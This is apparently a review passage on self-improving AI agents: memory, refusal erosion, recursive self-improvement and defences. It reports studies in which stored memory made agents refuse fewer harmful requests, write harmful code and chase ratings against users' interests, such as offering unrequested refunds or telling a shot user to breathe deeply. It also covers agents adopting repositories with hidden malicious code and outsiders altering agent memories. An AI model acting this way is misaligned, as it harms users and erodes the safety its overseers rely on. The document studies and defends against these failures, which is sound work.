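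Memory can also make coding agents fail at tasks they solve without it. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined such failures and found that some retrieved entries looked relevant but led the agent to make wrong assumptions. Others described how the agent had checked earlier work, which made the agent too confident that its new work was correct.

### Fewer refusals

An agent's memory can also affect how it responds to harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's attempts to improve itself have unintended and harmful results. They tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past work, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the backbone model. The agent first collected strategies over three rounds of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, and then received requests for harmful code from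 the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

| Memory | Refused (%) | Produced harmful code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Strategies from repairing software | 54.4 | 20.6 |
| The same, labelled "for reference only" | 66.9 | 13.1 |

In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor met the benchmark's definition of success. The label in the last row also included an instruction for the agent to make its own decision based on the current situation. This label helped, but the agent still refused far fewer requests than it had without memory.

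The strategies also made the prompt longer, which could make a model less cautious regardless of what the extra text contains. A separate group, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected memories only from harmless tasks. As a control, the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows what percentage of harmful requests an agent using ReasoningBank carried out in a web browser.

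| Backbone model | No memory | With memory | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Prompt length therefore explains little of the increase. Zhao and colleagues also tested Agent Workflow Memory with seven models on three benchmarks, and the rate of harmful behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons. Giving the agent more entries at a time raised the rate further. They attribute this to the entries all describing how to complete a task but not when to stop.

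Part of the increase in unsafe responses may come from greater competence rather than less caution. In 18% to 39% of the household cases where memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one, depending on the model, the memory mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. In those cases, the agent without memory had probably failed at the harmful task instead of refusing it.

In a more realistic test, the agent also received 50 harmful tasks while building its memory. When the memory included refusals of such tasks, the rate of harmful behaviour rose much less. But the agent completed fewer harmless tasks because it started refusing some of them.

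### Learning what earns a good rating

When an agent stores users' ratings with its past actions, it may learn to pursue the ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In a customer-service case, the history might show that refunds had led to high ratings, and the agent would then offer a refund to someone who hadn't asked for one. In a medical case, the agent responded to a user who had been shot by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing.

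The seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases with the histories, and in none without them. The "for reference only" label reduced the rate to 51.4%.

The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the cases show how a model uses such a memory, not how often an agent would build one. They also ran one simulation in which a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By round 60, its unsafe responses had risen sharply. The simulation used one model and only ten test requests at each check, but it shows that a single rewarded mistake can be enough to make an agent less safe.

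*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses. The last column is for agents that received a safety reminder.

| Scenario | No memory | With memory | With memory and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
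| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any scenario, with or without memory. The other ten models averaged between 62.5% and 80% unsafe responses with memory, so the effect is common but not inevitable. The reminder did little in the customer service cases and made two models worse in the sales cases.

Several of the same researchers worked on both tests, so this one is not fully independent of the first. Each scenario seems to have only ten cases, so one case changes a model's score by ten points. A language model judged the responses and rated many sales responses unsafe even without memory, whereas the 2025 test had found none. The two tests' rates are therefore not directly comparable, but the increase within each test is large.

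### Content from outside

The entries discussed so far came from an agent's own work or from histories that researchers wrote. Agents also read web pages, messages, documents and other people's code. If an agent saves something from these sources, a stranger's text can influence a later session, and the prompt may not show where that text came from. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such interference, cites studies in which outsiders changed agents' memories with high success rates.

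Liu and colleagues measured how readily agents accept harmful material when adding to their collection of tools. The researchers hid malicious code in 371 code repositories, and the agents accepted 82% to 95% of them, depending on the model. This test was about code, so it doesn't measure how often a planted note would change an agent's behaviour.

In the earlier version of this test, Shao and colleagues told the agent to assess whether a repository was safe before adopting it and to refuse if it wasn't. Refusals rose from 7.3% to 69.0% with Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent still failed to refuse almost a third of the repositories. Every repository in the test was harmful, so it is unclear how many safe ones the more cautious agent would have rejected.

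Designers can combine several defences.

| Defence | What it does | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Record whether an entry came from the user, the agent or a web page | The model may ignore the label, and a summary needs the labels of all its sources |
| Write permissions | Stop outside text from adding or changing entries without approval | The agent learns less from what it reads, or people have to approve more |
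| Admission checks | Keep wrong or harmful entries out | Careful checks take extra work, and weak ones make mistakes in both directions |
| Separate stores | Keep one user's entries out of another user's sessions | A useful lesson from one user's work can't help another |
| Deletion | Remove an entry that has caused harm | Someone has to find the entry and everything based on it |

Source labels are more useful if the scaffold enforces them. The model can disregard the "for reference only" label, and the rate of unsafe responses stayed above 50% with it. The scaffold could instead refuse to make a payment, whatever the model decides, if the only instruction to pay came from an entry copied from a web page. But if the agent rewrites the copied text as a lesson of its own, the scaffold has to carry the original label over to the lesson.

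The experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives some idea of how much accurate admission checks help. Replacing the language model's judgments with correct ones raised success by 7.5 points on hospital records and 14 points on driving. In practice, that accuracy would require a person or a reliable automatic test to check every entry.

*DriftGuard* sorts existing defences into filtering memory entries, tracking where they came from, and controlling the links between them. Its own method is meant to identify which retrieved entry caused the agent's behaviour to change. This could help identify which entry to delete, because the harmful one may look no different from the others.

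### Deleting private facts

An assistant that remembers a user's allergy is storing medical information that needs protection. The simplest protection is to keep private entries out of prompts that don't need them, because a model can't reveal a fact it never received. Including them and relying on the model not to reveal them is riskier. In *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with memory, Phi-3.5-mini passed only 10 of 24 tests of information leakage, and three Qwen models passed between 1 and 9. These models are much smaller than those in commercial assistants, so larger models may do better. Ordinary retrieval and filtering by recency also did worse on the benchmark than no filtering, so a standard search can't be expected to protect private entries.

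Stored code can expose private information too. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records, then later reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Deleting a fact is harder than storing it, and a complete deletion takes several steps. Suppose a user asks her assistant to forget that she had surgery. The assistant deletes the entry "surgery on March 3", but an earlier consolidation had also produced the summary "she prefers afternoon meetings while she recovers". A search for "surgery" would miss this summary, which still reveals that she was ill.

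1. Find the original entry and every summary or lesson that used it. This is reliable only if the system recorded the sources when it wrote them.
2. Delete the affected summaries and write them again from the remaining sources. The new versions may lose other details.
3. Remove the fact from the search index, the raw logs and any older versions of the memory kept for rollback.

The links in PACMI could help with the first step, but the system uses them to mark entries as outdated while keeping the history. This lets an assistant answer questions about the past. However, a user who wants something forgotten needs the history erased too.

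Raw logs create a similar conflict. They are useful for recovering details and rebuilding the memory, but they also contain everything the user said, including what she later asked the assistant to forget. A developer can delete logs after a fixed period, but then less data will be available for a later rebuild.

### Can people check what an agent has learned?

Memory in text has an advantage over learning in weights because a person can read, correct or delete an entry. Deleting a note that refunds lead to high ratings, for example, removes its influence at once and leaves the other entries alone. There is no comparable way to find and remove one lesson from a model's weights. Shao and colleagues also studied models that had become less safe by training on their own output. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original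 level. Developers can go back to an older copy of the weights, but they then lose everything useful that the model has learned since.

Reading a whole store can take many hours. The hospital-records agent had 2,411 entries when it saved every attempt, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 20 hours. When it saved only correct attempts and deleted rarely used and unhelpful entries, it had 248 entries, which would take about two hours to read. Its accuracy was also higher, at 42.9% compared with 13.0%. Regular pruning can therefore make a store easier to review, provided that the judgments about what to save and delete are accurate.

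Someone who carefully reads an agent's memory could still miss what makes it unsafe. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, every entry came from a harmless task, so none was obviously bad. The harm came from retrieving these entries when the agent faced a harmful request. A reviewer therefore also needs to know which entries the agent read before it acted.

*MemScope* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind ChronoMem) provides tools for this. It uses a language model to repair an agent's memory code. One tool displays the stored entries. Another repeats a past search and shows which entries matched, which ones the code selected, and what it returned. On GAIA, the set of tasks for general assistants, accuracy was 86.67% when the repairing model had these tools and full records of the tasks, 70.00% with the records alone, and 63.33% with only summaries. These percentages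 are consistent with 26, 21 and 19 correct answers out of 30, so adding the tools gained about five tasks. The experiment tested whether a model could find faults in memory code. It did not test whether a person could find dangerous entries, though that also requires seeing what the search returned.

Developers can also test an agent's behaviour without reading its memory entries. Zhao and colleagues repeated their safety tests every 20 steps as the memory grew. Harmful behaviour rose early and didn't return to its starting level. Developers could run similar tests on an agent in use after every batch of new entries, first with its memory on and then with it off. If the agent fails only with memory on, they can stop it from using the new entries while they look for the cause.

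## How far can an agent improve while its model stays fixed?

Even if every entry in the store is true, safe and easy to find, the same backbone model still has to read and act on it. Suppose Tuesday's agent retrieves a note that the date helper fails during the hour that occurs twice when the clocks go back. The note helps only if the model can write code that distinguishes the two occurrences. If it can't, better search won't solve the problem.

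### The argument for a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. In this analogy, a better scaffold lets the model do more but cannot make the model itself more skilful.

They also state the argument formally. Let *V*₀ be the agent's starting quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and *ηₜ* its average gain in round *t*. Then

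Σ *ηₜ* ≤ 1 − *V*₀

An agent that starts with a score of 0.60 out of 1 can gain at most 0.40, so if it keeps improving, its gains must shrink towards zero. But this would also be true of an agent that got a new model every week, so this limit alone doesn't show that a fixed model restricts how far an agent can improve. That claim also requires assuming that each set of weights *W* has its own maximum score *V*\*(*W*), which no scaffold the model can build will exceed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved this assumption.

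Even if a fixed model limits how far an agent can improve, that limit may be far above what agents do now, because code and tools can do things that the model does badly. GPT-4o, for example, solved nearly every Game of 24 puzzle once it had saved a program for them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation, which it can use in later rounds to check repairs it couldn't check before. Accumulated knowledge may work similarly. People today can do far more than their ancestors of a few thousand years ago, mostly because they have writing, tools and other people's results rather than better brains.

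Both arguments can be right. A fixed model may eventually limit how far an agent can improve, but the existence of a limit wouldn't show how close the agent is to it.

### Do the gains run out?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 GitHub issues, scoring it by the share of tests passed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent's best score on each issue rose by an average of 9.7 percentage points in the second round, 3.6 in the third and 3.3 in the fourth. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, the average gains were 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points.

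These curves flatten, but the model isn't necessarily the cause. Tasks that the agent has already solved contribute zero to later averages, and the unsolved ones are harder. The researchers also found that changes tended to get smaller from one commit to the next in 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. Human programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools existed. The researchers propose, but haven't run, an experiment that keeps the model fixed and adds abilities to the scaffold one at a time, to see whether the agent can then solve tasks it never solved before.

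*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment by the company Weco AI. The company's system, AIDE², improves an agent that does machine-learning research and similar work. The agent repeatedly edits a program to raise the program's score, for instance in a forecasting competition. AIDE² repeats four steps.

1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
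2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed budget in dollars for each. It sees only a public score.
3. A program tests its solutions on hidden data and averages the results into a grade.
4. The new version replaces the best one only if its grade is higher.

The run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven of them, between steps 2 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's product, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The accepted rewrites added about 0.011 each on average. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so some rewrites may have been accepted partly by luck. In two other runs, AIDE² accepted only two and four rewrites.

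Tests on other benchmarks are better evidence. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Weco's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

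The gains carried over to all four benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. But most of the improvement came before step 47, and after that only the ALE-Bench score rose clearly. The other three seem to have plateaued, though we can't tell from a single run whether a longer search would have improved them further. The comparison with Weco's product is also less impressive than it first appears, because the product did no better than the agent's starting version on ALE-Bench and was level with the final version on FML-Bench.

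Many of the accepted changes were to memory. The starting version pasted the complete history of its attempts into every prompt. The final version used a short summary of the first and most recent attempts, and added up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of its attempts had crashed. By the end of a run, the final version's prompts were about 7 to 50 times smaller than the starting version's, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for further attempts. Part of the gain may come from correcting an obviously wasteful design, which can only be done once.

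Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes mattered. One new rule penalises attempts with suspiciously high scores. When they replayed it on the test runs, the rule had never changed which attempt the agent chose.

Published results probably make progress look steadier than it is. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) points out that researchers who improve an agent by revising its notes or prompts typically report a win on the one benchmark where the method helps.

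### Do stronger models gain more?

If the model limits what a scaffold can achieve, a stronger model should benefit more from a better scaffold, and some results fit this. ALMA's memory designs added about 13 percentage points with GPT-5-mini and 6 with the weaker GPT-5-nano. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a system in which a model designs its own improvement process as it works. The system beat more fixed procedures with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one.

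AIDE², however, provides some evidence that a better scaffold can make up for a weaker model. Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting and final versions of the scaffold with three models and a larger budget. On ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final version, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting version. But 48 of the starting version's runs ended early because the history no longer fit in the context window, so this comparison also includes the benefit of avoiding that failure. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 gained almost nothing from the final version.

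A strong model may have less to gain from a scaffold because it already does well or doesn't need the help, while a weak model may have more to gain but be unable to follow a complicated procedure. The size of an improvement is therefore weak evidence of how close a model is to its ceiling.

### Putting experience into the weights

Training the model can change the limit on how far the agent can improve. SEAL, in which a model writes its own training text, uses two nested loops. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) first used it in *Self-Adapting Language Models* to teach a model facts from a passage.

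1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A program trains a copy of the model on the self-edit. It adjusts only a small set of added weights, which is cheaper than changing all of them.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program rewards the self-edits that led to the best answers and trains the model to write more like them.

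This raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and training text the model wrote itself worked better than text from GPT-4.1. But the copy still got more than half the questions wrong. An agent that can retrieve the passage doesn't have to remember it, so SEAL is a poor substitute for retrieval when the source is available.

A second test is better evidence that training can add an ability. A model with one billion parameters solved no visual puzzles when given a few examples of each in its prompt. In SEAL, the model instead chose how to generate extra practice puzzles and how to train on them, and each set of choices was called a self-edit. After it learned to make these choices, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training.

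SEAL takes a lot of computation because it trains and tests a separate copy of the model for every candidate self-edit. With 15 candidates for each of the 11 training puzzles, it needed 165 copies. New training can also erase what the model learned before. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this weakness to the lack of any check on new edits, and adds a test that each edit must pass before the system accepts it.

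*ENGRAM* (2026) describes a more cautious way to move an agent's experience into its weights. The agent first stores its experience, along with demonstrations from a teacher, in an outside memory. One check selects skills for training. After training, a second check compares the new model without retrieval (*c* empty) against the old model with it. If the new model passes, the agent may delete the memory entries for that skill. Otherwise it continues to retrieve them. A separate archive of training examples remains for later training.

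The second check matters because training doesn't always work. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) is a pre-registered study, so the researchers fixed their plan before seeing the results. It compared two ways of giving lessons to an embodied agent (one that acts through a body) and found that the lessons helped only when they were in the agent's context. In Sarukkai and colleagues' tests, by contrast, training on successful trajectories did slightly better than retrieving them on two of three benchmarks.

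Another approach trains the model to manage its memory but keeps the entries outside its weights. *Agentic Memory* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to store, retrieve, summarise and delete entries, rewarding it for how well the whole task turns out. The agent can still correct a fact by editing an entry, but its skill at managing entries is in the weights. According to *Memory Type Varies* (2026), memory managers trained this way consistently beat fixed rules on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, though both benchmarks test memory for conversations rather than learning from work.

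| | Retrieving experience | Training on experience |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The agent can use an entry on its next task | The agent has to wait for training and tests |
| Cost | Low at first, but every retrieved entry lengthens a prompt | High at first, but no search or extra text afterwards |
| Forgetting | Old entries remain, though a search may miss them | New training can overwrite old abilities |
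| Undoing a mistake | Someone deletes the entry and anything based on it | Developers restore older weights and lose later learning |
| Inspection | People can read the entries | People have to infer what changed from the model's behaviour |
| New abilities | Limited by what the model can do with the text | Possible, but not guaranteed |

An agent can combine revising text, such as prompts and scaffold code, with training the model's weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between the two. After learning one task, models trained this way could still learn a second, while models trained only by reinforcement learning fell to nearly 0% on it. Keeping task-specific advice in text may make it easier to train the weights on other tasks.

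### Better agents, faster learners and better improvers

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that researchers use similar terms for very different goals. Three kinds of improvement are easy to confuse:

- A better agent does more tasks correctly. Tuesday's agent fixes 40 of 50 bugs instead of 30.
- A faster learner gains more from the same experience. It reaches 40 bugs after practising on 20 tasks instead of 100.
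- A better improver makes better changes to an agent. If the old and new versions each spend a week rewriting the same agent, the new version's result is better.

Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense requires the last of these. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines it as a loop in which a lasting change improves both a system's performance and its ability to make further improvements.

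There is plenty of evidence that an agent can improve while its model stays fixed. AIDE² is one example. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, reports another, in which an agent raised its success rate on a sample of SWE-Bench Verified from 17% to 53% by editing its own code.

The evidence that agents can become faster learners is weaker. Agents with ALMA's memory designs learn more from the same practice tasks than agents with most hand-made designs, but that doesn't show they would learn faster at everything.

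An agent may get better at its tasks without getting better at making improvements. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) cites the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which found that an agent's current score doesn't always match its potential for self-improvement. That system instead rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do. The strongest evidence for better improvers comes from Hyperagents, where experienced meta agents improved a new grading agent much faster than fresh ones did, although their lead had almost disappeared after 200 rounds.

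### The ignition test

In the main AIDE² run, Weco's human-engineered product made every change to the agent. The product then edited each accepted version, but those versions never did the editing themselves. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. By the strict definition, the run shows only that a fixed improver can produce better agents.

They then tested the strict claim directly in what they call the ignition test, which compares the grades reached when a new and an old improver each spend 50 steps improving the same agent. The new improver was the version from step 47, and the old one was Weco's product. Both started by improving the step-47 version, and each did this three times.

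The new improver reached an average grade of 0.780 and the old one 0.782. The new improver's average neared its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the old one, so it may have been faster. But the runs varied too much to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The test showed no sign that the new version was a much worse improver, but it also didn't show the advantage that a self-reinforcing loop needs.

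More runs would help, but they take a lot of resources because every step involves testing a complete research agent on many tasks. The final grades are also close to the original run's 0.778. If these tasks leave little room for grades above 0.78, even a much better improver would have trouble scoring noticeably higher.

### Is the larger loop strong enough?

AI companies don't keep their models fixed. They use current models to help develop the next ones, so a larger feedback loop is possible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop could keep accelerating progress without more researchers or computing power. Their condition is

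*r* · *u* · *k* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1% increase in research effort. They set it at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *k* measures how much that score rises as algorithms become more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The condition therefore requires *u* to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

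To estimate *u*, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and that Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product of the three values is about 0.56. One extra point of capability would therefore lead to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. If the gain per point reached the 15% threshold, each point would lead to another full point, and the process would sustain itself.

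Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is currently too weak for this but is probably strengthening. Their inputs are very uncertain. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9% estimate, and the conclusion would reverse.

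In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the probability at 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues list evidence of a move toward more automation, including figures that companies measured themselves. Anthropic reported that one of its models made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious about acceleration. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave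 an 8% chance.

Clark's forecast is consistent with the calculation, because a system could build its successor without human help and still not speed up progress. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or experiments might need more computing power than the company has. AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of its computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the computation in that part to zero, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. An agent that can rewrite its memory but not its model may face a similar limit.
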